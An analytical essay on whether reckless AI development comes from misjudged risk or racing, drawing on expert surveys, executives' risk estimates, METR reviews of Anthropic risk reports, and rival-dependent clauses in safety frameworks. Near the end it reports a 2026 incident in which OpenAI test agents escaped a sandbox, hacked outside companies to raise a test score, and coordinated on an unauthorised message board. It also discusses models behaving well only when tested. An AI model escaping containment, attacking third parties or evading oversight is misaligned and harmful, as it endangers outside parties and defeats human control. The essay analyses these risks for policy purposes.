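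Asking for the probability of a named disaster may push answers up. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) makes this objection to the AI Impacts survey and contrasts it with a University College London survey that asked open-ended questions. But the 3 percent in that headline is a share of researchers, not a probability. A researcher mainly worried about disinformation could also think that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction.

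### Do people who know more worry more?

If low estimates come from ignorance, people who know more about AI safety should worry more. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 people who replied, about 10 percent, rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

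The respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The first group tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and knew less about safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

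In the survey's detailed results, 21 percent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the other 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The survey's most repeated finding, that only 21 percent had heard of the idea, is therefore a mistake. It appears in Field's abstract, and Intelligibberish repeats it.

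Lack of familiarity was only weakly linked to lower concern, though Field concludes that the two were "strongly correlated." The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Much of this correlation could come from the safety researchers, who were far more familiar with the terms and far more worried than everyone else. The percentages and averages in the paper imply that only seven or eight of them answered the questions about beliefs.

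The correlation also doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers or choose a career in safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which presumably attracted people who were already worried. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they were the less informed group.

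Field also ran a small experiment that tested cause and effect more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. The test is weak because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and they read for only a few minutes. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the arguments to experts would change their minds.

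Self-interest could also lower people's estimates. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. But only about 14 respondents were from industry, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The survey therefore cannot settle whether people who profit from AI play down its dangers. It also did not single out the few executives who decide what to build.

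### Are the leaders' own figures too low?

Several of those executives have published estimates, though mostly in interviews.

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | June 2011 | 5 to 50% | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10 to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilization |
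| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10 to 20% | AI ending humanity |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Others have avoided numbers. Sam Altman gave none in his 2015 warning about the greatest threat to humanity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in 2025 but said the risk was not zero.

Häggström has a point that people who talk like this cannot be unaware of the danger. Their figures are also higher than those of most researchers. Amodei's first range starts at 10 percent, which is what the median expert on the 2026 panel gave for a mass-death catastrophe this century if progress was rapid. Amodei's wording covers more kinds of disaster, which explains part of the difference. Anyone who thinks Amodei underestimates the risk must therefore think the typical expert does too. That may be true, but surveys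 cannot prove it. The case for it has to rest on arguments about AI itself, such as those Yudkowsky uses to reach a figure near 100 percent.

An estimate can sound alarming and still be low enough to cause recklessness. In the worked example, the true risk of going fast is 40 percent, and an actor with an enmity of 0.2 goes fast whenever it estimates that risk at below 25 percent. A leader in that position who announced a 20 percent chance of catastrophe would sound frightened, but would be going fast only because the estimate was too low.

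The published figures also leave out the risk from a company's own system, which matters most for that company's decision. Two leaders could both put the overall risk at 25 percent for different reasons. One might think that every company's system carries a 25 percent risk. The other might think that their company has a one in three chance of building the decisive system, and that its AI carries a 5 percent risk and everyone else's 35 percent. The second belief is behind the Saviour's Trap, in which each side hurries because it thinks it is the safer developer.

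*Making Sense of the Death Race* raised a different doubt, that some executives do not quite believe what they say about the risk. An executive can easily give a risk estimate on a podcast, and nobody can check whether they use the same estimate when deciding on a release. A company's formal risk assessments are better evidence of the beliefs behind its decisions, because the company has to explain its reasoning in them.

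### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its own models in August 2026, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment, points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The rating covers the models Anthropic had at the time, while Amodei's 25 percent was about AI in general, including systems that do not exist yet, so the two do not contradict each other.

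In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers severe, broad misalignment that no one has noticed very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists.

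Four pieces of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic considers each enough to make hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them works if each could be wrong independently of the others. But if models can tell when they are being tested and behave well for that reason, both the tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading in the same way. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, had raised it in March when reviewing an earlier Anthropic assessment (METR, 2026).

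METR's researchers reviewed the new argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had probably been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

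They also doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result means little if the same methods would also give it for a dangerous model. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If the methods would give a rating of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high, that rating should lower the observer's estimate only to about 16 percent. If the methods rated a high risk as "low" only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 3 percent.

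METR saw a fuller version of the report than the public did. Some of the examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider relying on the public version would therefore have been too confident in the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

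The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, complaining in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. If he is right, its rating may not depend much on the evidence. The rise from "very low" to "low" is some evidence against this, because it shows that the rating can change.

### Right for poor reasons

If METR is right, Anthropic did not misjudge the current risk by the definition used here, because both rated it as low. But agreement about one model does not rule out sharp disagreement about the next. For example, if a takeover requires a model that is capable of it, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards, a developer and an outside reviewer could agree about the total risk but disagree about how likely each condition is.

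| | Capable enough | Misaligned, if capable | Safeguards fail, if misaligned | Total risk | Total risk once models are capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

The developer and the reviewer both put the risk from the current model at 0.1 percent. Once models are certainly capable enough, the developer's estimate rises to 0.5 percent and the reviewer's to 10 percent. If the reviewer is right, the developer's mistake does no harm until the models improve. By then, a good record may have made the developer more confident.

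METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk from two earlier models was low. That reason weakens as models become more capable. Unless safeguards and methods for detecting misalignment improve as fast, an honest estimate of the risk has to go up.

Reviewers can find clearer mistakes when a company's claims are more specific than "the risk is low". In one case involving biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic discovered that a classifier, an automatic filter meant to catch dangerous uses of its models, had had a gap for eleven months. It then judged that the risk during those months had been higher than it had thought. The danger was misuse by people, not an AI takeover, but this is a documented case of a developer underestimating a risk because it did not know that a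 safeguard was failing.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk from AI that automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than safety work. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Because Anthropic had set this threshold in advance, outsiders could argue about whether the models had crossed it without knowing the true takeover risk.

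Rivalry between developers limits how far the public can follow such arguments. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but other experts cannot check them against the missing evidence. A race can therefore make a mistaken estimate harder to correct, even when the developer allows an outside review.

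Most of this evidence is about Anthropic, whose mistakes may be better known than its rivals' only because it has published a long argument that others can check for errors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was based on a broader pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

### Would a better estimate change anyone's behaviour?

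Even a perfect survey of beliefs could not show what people would do if their beliefs changed. Field found that respondents who took the risk more seriously also wanted artificial general intelligence to arrive later, one of the strongest correlations in the data. But they were describing what they wanted the world to do, and a company director might want everyone to slow down yet refuse to do so alone. General attitudes to technology could also explain both answers, in which case changing someone's risk estimate might not change the timing they prefer.

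Surveys could get closer to the question by asking the people who make the decisions for two more numbers. One is the takeover risk at which they would slow down alone. The other is the risk at which they would accept a binding agreement that slowed everyone down. In the worked example, an actor with an enmity of 0.2 would slow down alone above 25 percent and sign an agreement above about 9 percent. An actor with an enmity of 1 would slow down alone only above 59 percent, and sign above about 32 percent. (The agreement is the one described earlier, which cuts the risk to 5 percent whoever wins.)

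Both actors might answer "10 percent" if an ordinary survey asked for the probability of catastrophe, but only the first would slow down alone if it learned that the risk was 40 percent. Asking for the extra numbers would reveal this difference, as long as the directors answered honestly and knew how they would behave under pressure.

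## What developers say and what their safety rules allow

Nobody has published the level of takeover risk at which the head of an AI company would slow down even if competitors didn't. The closest available evidence is the reasons these people give for building AI and their companies' published safety frameworks, which specify the risks that require particular safeguards or a halt. The frameworks are slightly better evidence because critics can hold a company to its published rules, whereas leaders can give reasons without committing to anything.

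### Optimism, habit and shallow belief

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats rivalry as a secondary cause of reckless AI development, but begins by granting that game theory explains some of it. An engineer at OpenAI may expect AI to kill everyone, yet reason that OpenAI would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. Staying brings a six- or seven-figure salary, the respect of important people and perhaps a share of enormous power if things go well. Some people at the companies say that a race to the bottom is inevitable and that they might as well enjoy it.

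This engineer is ignoring an externality. They aren't racing in the sense used here, because they don't mind who wins. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. An engineer whose work adds that much to the risk hardly changes their own chance of dying.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such calculations explain less than cynics suppose, and put more weight on optimism. They compare AI executives to a first-time bridge builder who sees a 20 percent chance of delays while dismissing letters from engineers about the retaining walls. A veteran who gave the same figure could point to a record of finished bridges. To Yudkowsky and Soares, a number like the first-time builder's sounds like what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to cause worry. They also think that executives fall for a single high-level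 idea that is supposed to make the technical problems go away. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, similarly believed that large doses of vitamin C could cure everything from cancer to heart disease.

People also get used to risk. By the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades despite extensive research. It fell about a hundredfold after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards. Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, suspect that the profession had got used to a death rate that compared well with the rest of medicine. This is the essay's best evidence, because anaesthetists knew the death rate and were not racing anyone.

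People can get used to a risk without misjudging it. An AI researcher who hears every week that the risk is 20 percent may still believe it but stop reacting. Learning that it was actually 40 percent might then change very little. The anaesthetists had known the death rate all along, and they improved when they adopted a common standard.

Shallow belief is harder to identify. Before OpenAI existed, Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares see no grief or horror in the remark, which suggests to them that Altman did not really believe it. They add that in 2015, talk of the end of the world could also bring in attention and tens of millions of dollars.

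If this theory is right, a leader who announces a 20 percent risk may be building as though it were 2 percent. The leader would then be misjudging the risk despite stating a realistic-sounding number. But the theory is hard to test, because critics can use it to discount almost anything an executive says.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask who ends up running AI companies. In 2015, people who called the danger real and unacceptable, including the two of them, got puzzled looks and little sympathy. Some people at the time thought aligning superintelligence might be hard in the way that launching rockets is hard, but none of them founded OpenAI. Nearly all the people who did start AI companies had heard the arguments, often from Yudkowsky and Soares in person, and had persuaded themselves that it would be fine.

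Selection like this can produce optimistic leaders even from an unbiased population. Suppose that 100 people could start an AI company, and that their risk estimates vary around a true figure of 40 percent as much as those of the five developers in the earlier example. If only those who put the risk below 25 percent go ahead, there will be about 16 of them, and their average estimate will be 17 percent. That is close to the figures company leaders have published, but unbiased founders would also estimate 17 percent if that were the true risk. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to careers, so persuading one founder not to start a company does little good if the other 15 go ahead.

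Much of this account is guesswork, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury and Thomas Midgley with the lead he insisted was safe, but we can't infer from a list of inventors who harmed themselves how common such people are. Yudkowsky and Soares give competition a larger role in another essay written to accompany the book, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. They argue that companies that cut corners often do well because they get products to market sooner and more cheaply than their rivals.

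### Which rival came first?

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest argument against the racing explanation is that people at AI companies began to cite China as a reason for their work only after OpenAI had started. They suspect that this reason is popular because it sounds like it could justify the work, whether or not it is anyone's real motive.

The timing is evidence against China as the original motive, but not against rivalry, because OpenAI's founders saw Google as a rival. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In a 2017 email, two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google owned, could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship.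 They objected to a company structure that might let Musk do the same. Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman sent the first email in the same year as the public warning that AI threatened humanity's existence. So at least one founder acknowledged the danger and feared that a rival would win from the start, much as the racing explanation predicts. The emails are better evidence than interviews because they were private. But Altman was also trying to win over a rich backer who already distrusted Google, so he had good reason to stress the rivalry.

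Altman's judgment in the emails that nobody could stop the technology may have been mistaken. If it was, OpenAI's founders helped to start the race they thought they were joining. A well-funded second laboratory gave DeepMind a new reason to hurry.

In June 2025 Musk gave a somewhat different reason for building AI at his own company, xAI. He said that not wanting to "make Terminator real" had held him back for years, until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not," and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Altman said something similar in 2019, that "technology happens because it is possible," a remark Häggström quotes.

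This is closer to fatalism than to racing. A racer thinks that winning will make the world, or at least themselves, better off, while a fatalist thinks their own part makes no difference and so feels free to enjoy it. Making a rival's victory less frightening would weaken the racer's motive but not the fatalist's, whereas an agreement that bound everyone would address both. By Musk's account, belief in the danger led to some restraint, which other people's progress then undid. That account is a little generous to Musk, since he had helped to found OpenAI ten years earlier.

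People can start a company out of optimism or curiosity and then keep it going because they fear rivals. A developer's original motives therefore matter less here than whether it would stop now if its rivals did.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a partial test, which is whether developers at least raise the idea of a treaty. Leaders have since begun to pass something like it, though so far only in words. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards for the industry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Amodei has also called for pacing.

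Altman and Brockman ask for joint limits while continuing to build, which fits the racing explanation, but they do not claim that competition forces them to build. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI," citing scientific discovery, medical treatments and national security, and they praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. A company that wants to continue for the benefits, but would accept limits on the most capable systems, is partly racing and partly taking a risk it knows about.

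### Accepting the risk knowingly

A few prominent people in AI have seemed untroubled by the prospect of AI wiping out humanity. According to a report that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Google's co-founder Larry Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has asked "is it so bad?" about a future in which AI kills everyone.

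Such people value a takeover differently from the decision formula, which sets its value at zero. They need not misjudge the risk or fear a rival. Suppose an actor values a takeover at t, where t = 1 means a takeover is as good as the actor's own safe victory. With the worked example's numbers, accurate beliefs and an enmity of 0.2, going fast is worth 0.564 + 0.4t and going carefully is worth 0.621 + 0.295t. The actor therefore goes fast if it values a takeover at more than about 54 percent of its own safe victory.

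But without a rival, the same actor would go fast only if it preferred a takeover to a safe victory or thought delay was very bad. Unusual values of this sort are therefore most dangerous in a race. Few leaders admit to holding them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is far more common for executives to regard extinction as bad but not treat it as an emergency.

Musk has come closest to describing an ordinary gamble. In 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat accepted that it might not be: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." The appeal he describes is seeing it happen, which does not depend on who wins the race.

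In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers build it. This is a reason for careful people to take part, but every developer can give the same reason, including one that wrongly thinks it is the careful one, as in the Saviour's Trap.

Häggström objects to all these gambles partly because the people at risk have not consented. Asking each person for permission, as doctors do with patients, would not work for AI, because giving eight billion people a veto would prohibit any large project. Häggström asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No such election had taken place when Häggström wrote in August 2025. Even such an election in the United States would leave out about 96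 percent of the people at risk, which is one reason Häggström also wants binding international agreements.

Häggström also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the company judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Häggström does not think competition excuses such releases. He compares going ahead because somebody else will, or because the market rewards it, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

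### Is China racing?

The belief that someone else will go ahead is a factual claim, and many researchers dispute it in the case of China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the three researchers who described the "dangerous valley", argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to win a race to superintelligence. Like Rendall and colleagues, he warned that talk of such a race could help cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares also thought China's public position in mid-2025 did not fit the idea that it was racing. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American leaders to destroy the world.

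The best reply is that Chinese companies' capabilities matter more than their government's current intentions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described artificial general intelligence as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talked in September 2025 about a path to superintelligence. American companies also started without a national plan. If a Chinese company came close to either, its government could quickly take an interest, and a rival a year behind would catch up with a leader that stopped for two years.

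The United States could lose its lead by stopping alone, as this reply shows, but it does not follow that China would refuse to stop as well. People who cite China often treat the two claims as the same, and dismiss an agreement because of an argument against a unilateral pause.

Misjudging a rival's intentions is a third kind of error, besides misjudging the technology and how far ahead the rival is. Suppose an actor knows the true takeover risks and has an enmity of 1. Under the decision formula, if its rival is racing, going fast is worth 0.42 and going carefully 0.285. If nobody else is racing, the actor is sure to finish first, so going fast is worth 0.6 and going carefully 0.95. It should therefore go fast only if it thinks its rival is more than 72 percent likely to be racing.

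Suppose the evidence about the other side supports a 50 percent chance and the actor believes 90 percent. The actor goes fast, and even the best research on AI risk wouldn't slow it down, because its estimate of that risk is already correct. It needs better intelligence about the other side, or an inspection. An onlooker who saw only its speed and its accurate statements about AI would mistake it for a well-informed racer.

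Whether China is racing too also affects which remedies could work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so a national law could restrain all three. Such a law could end the race if they are one another's only serious rivals, but not if China is also racing. Companies that would rather avoid a law therefore have a motive to say that China is racing. Officials should bear that motive in mind when they hear the claim, though it may still be true.

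### Rules that depend on rivals

Three leading companies have at some point written their rivals into their safety frameworks.

| Company | What depended on rivals | Published | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Whether it adopts its own protocols | February 2025 | Wording gone since September 2025 |
| OpenAI | How strict its safeguards must be | April 2025 | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
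| Anthropic | Whether it promises to delay dangerous systems | February 2026 | In force |

Google DeepMind's wording was the broadest. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." That phrase does not appear in the same passage of the September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company now says instead that its precautions will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

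Google DeepMind kept the newer wording in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. That version introduced a tighter security standard called Security Level 2+, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update. Rijo (2026) described the same standard in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, so version 3.1 was probably still in force then. Version 3.1 no longer makes adoption conditional on others, but it gives the reason a company would have for setting that condition.

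The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is more specific. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that loosening its rules would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

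OpenAI could meet the condition of staying stricter than its rival and still raise the total risk. Suppose a rival's system carries a 10 percent risk of takeover, and OpenAI then releases one with a 9 percent risk. OpenAI's system is the safer of the two, but if the dangers are independent, the total risk has risen from 10 to 18 percent. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

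OpenAI calls this reasoning "marginal risk", and it applies better to misuse than to takeover. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one model, a second model with the same ability adds little risk. But a second system that might escape human control adds its own risk of takeover, even if a similar system already exists.

The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the framework describes.

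### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy of September 2023 implicitly required it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the researchers Williams and Freund call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

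Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement, including that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, though the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such studies finish, because the studies take so long.

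Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But uncertain results made a weak case for action, and Anthropic found that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

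Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

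Some of these reasons are not about rivals, but they become reasons to continue because the developer has rivals. Without competitors, a developer that could not tell whether its system was dangerous, or could not secure it, would wait. Anthropic decided to change the requirement instead.

It said it worries that other developers are careless, but it did not say that losing would be as bad as a takeover. That worry can have the same effect as enmity. In the worked example, an actor with no enmity and an accurate estimate of its own risk goes fast once it puts the rival's risk above about 66 percent.

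Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is taking strong precautions, it will delay until it matches them. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though since April its policy has said that it may also pause in other circumstances.

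A sensible player in a trust dilemma would behave this way, holding back when others do. But the condition about competitors is hard to meet. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all four did would be 41 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026.

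### Evidence of racing, or an excuse?

Racing explains clauses like these better than misjudged risk does. A developer that thought its systems were harmless would have little reason to list the conditions under which they might cause a catastrophe, or to explain why it could not stop. Anthropic now publishes one list of safeguards that it plans to follow whatever other developers do, and another that it thinks the whole industry would need to follow to keep catastrophic risks low. It writes of the safeguards on the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

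The difference between the lists is Anthropic's own description of how far its promises fall short of what it would recommend if everyone acted together. That shortfall comes close to the definition of reckless development used here. Few companies in other industries publish a similar description.

But the clauses, like the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, reveal little about how large a developer thinks the risk is. A developer that underestimates the risk can sincerely blame competitors for a decision it would reverse if it knew the true risk.

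The clauses may also be excuses. Pausing would cost a company a lot of money, and citing rivals is a more respectable reason not to pause. Each company decides for itself whether its conditions apply. Anthropic also acted before it had to, since its policy says that the situation in which it would be pausing while others continued "has not yet arisen."

Critics made several of these points in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. One had heard from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company to commitments it could not later drop. Another complained that few people had mentioned the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stood to make when its shares went on sale. A third argued that a company truly forced to abandon good safety rules should be shouting for help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in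 their essay on reckless companies that a developer that feels forced to press ahead should be begging world leaders to end the race.

Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal and had earlier recommended "escape clauses" for cases where a less careful actor was close to building a more capable model. The critic answered that Anthropic could have written such a condition into the policy from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that attributing the change to competitive pressure is an oversimplification but doesn't seem wrong.

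Anthropic's promise about a clear lead provides a way to test whether competition is a real constraint or an excuse. A company that moves fast only because of careless rivals should slow down when none is close, whereas one that uses rivals as an excuse will keep claiming that its lead is too small, or its model not capable enough, for the promise to apply. Outsiders could tell the difference only if they knew how far ahead the company was and what it had found in its own safety tests, and they currently depend on Anthropic for most of that information.

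## How developers and governments responded when a 2026 incident raised the alarm

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the evidence that AI systems could escape human control became much stronger, while the companies building them kept competing. The period is therefore a rough natural experiment on the causes of recklessness. If the cause was misjudged risk, the stronger evidence should have led some developers to slow down on their own, whereas if it was racing, they should have asked for joint limits and carried on.

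### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm. The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test, and nobody had asked them to attack either company.

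OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. People first thought that one or two agents were responsible, but an outside review by METR found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

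The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, so it was a warning shot of the kind Carlsmith expected. Developers had to decide how much they could infer from it about more capable systems.

An earlier warning came in April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. That was almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident cannot have prompted Anthropic's interest in joint limits.

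According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in late September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the agents began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives had evidence of the risk and discounted it, which is close to the definition of misjudged risk. But they might also have believed the warnings and ignored them because they were in a hurry.

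### OpenAI pauses alone

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons.

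The company had another reason for its new safeguards besides the incident. On 7 August it had decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it slowed Astra's release. It told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

OpenAI seems to have restrained itself without an agreement, while its closest rival was not doing the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. OpenAI tightened its requirements rather than invoke its framework's clause about less careful competitors.

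One of OpenAI's changes is fairly good evidence that it had earlier misjudged the risk. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training and testing in which models used tools. After the incident, it required monitoring for all such training and testing of models above a certain capability. This took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI had the resources to do this earlier, and its competitors had not become any less threatening since then, so it most likely made the change because it now thought the danger was greater.

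Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He had been warning about AI since 2015, so his reaction may be what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of someone whose belief in the danger had been shallow.

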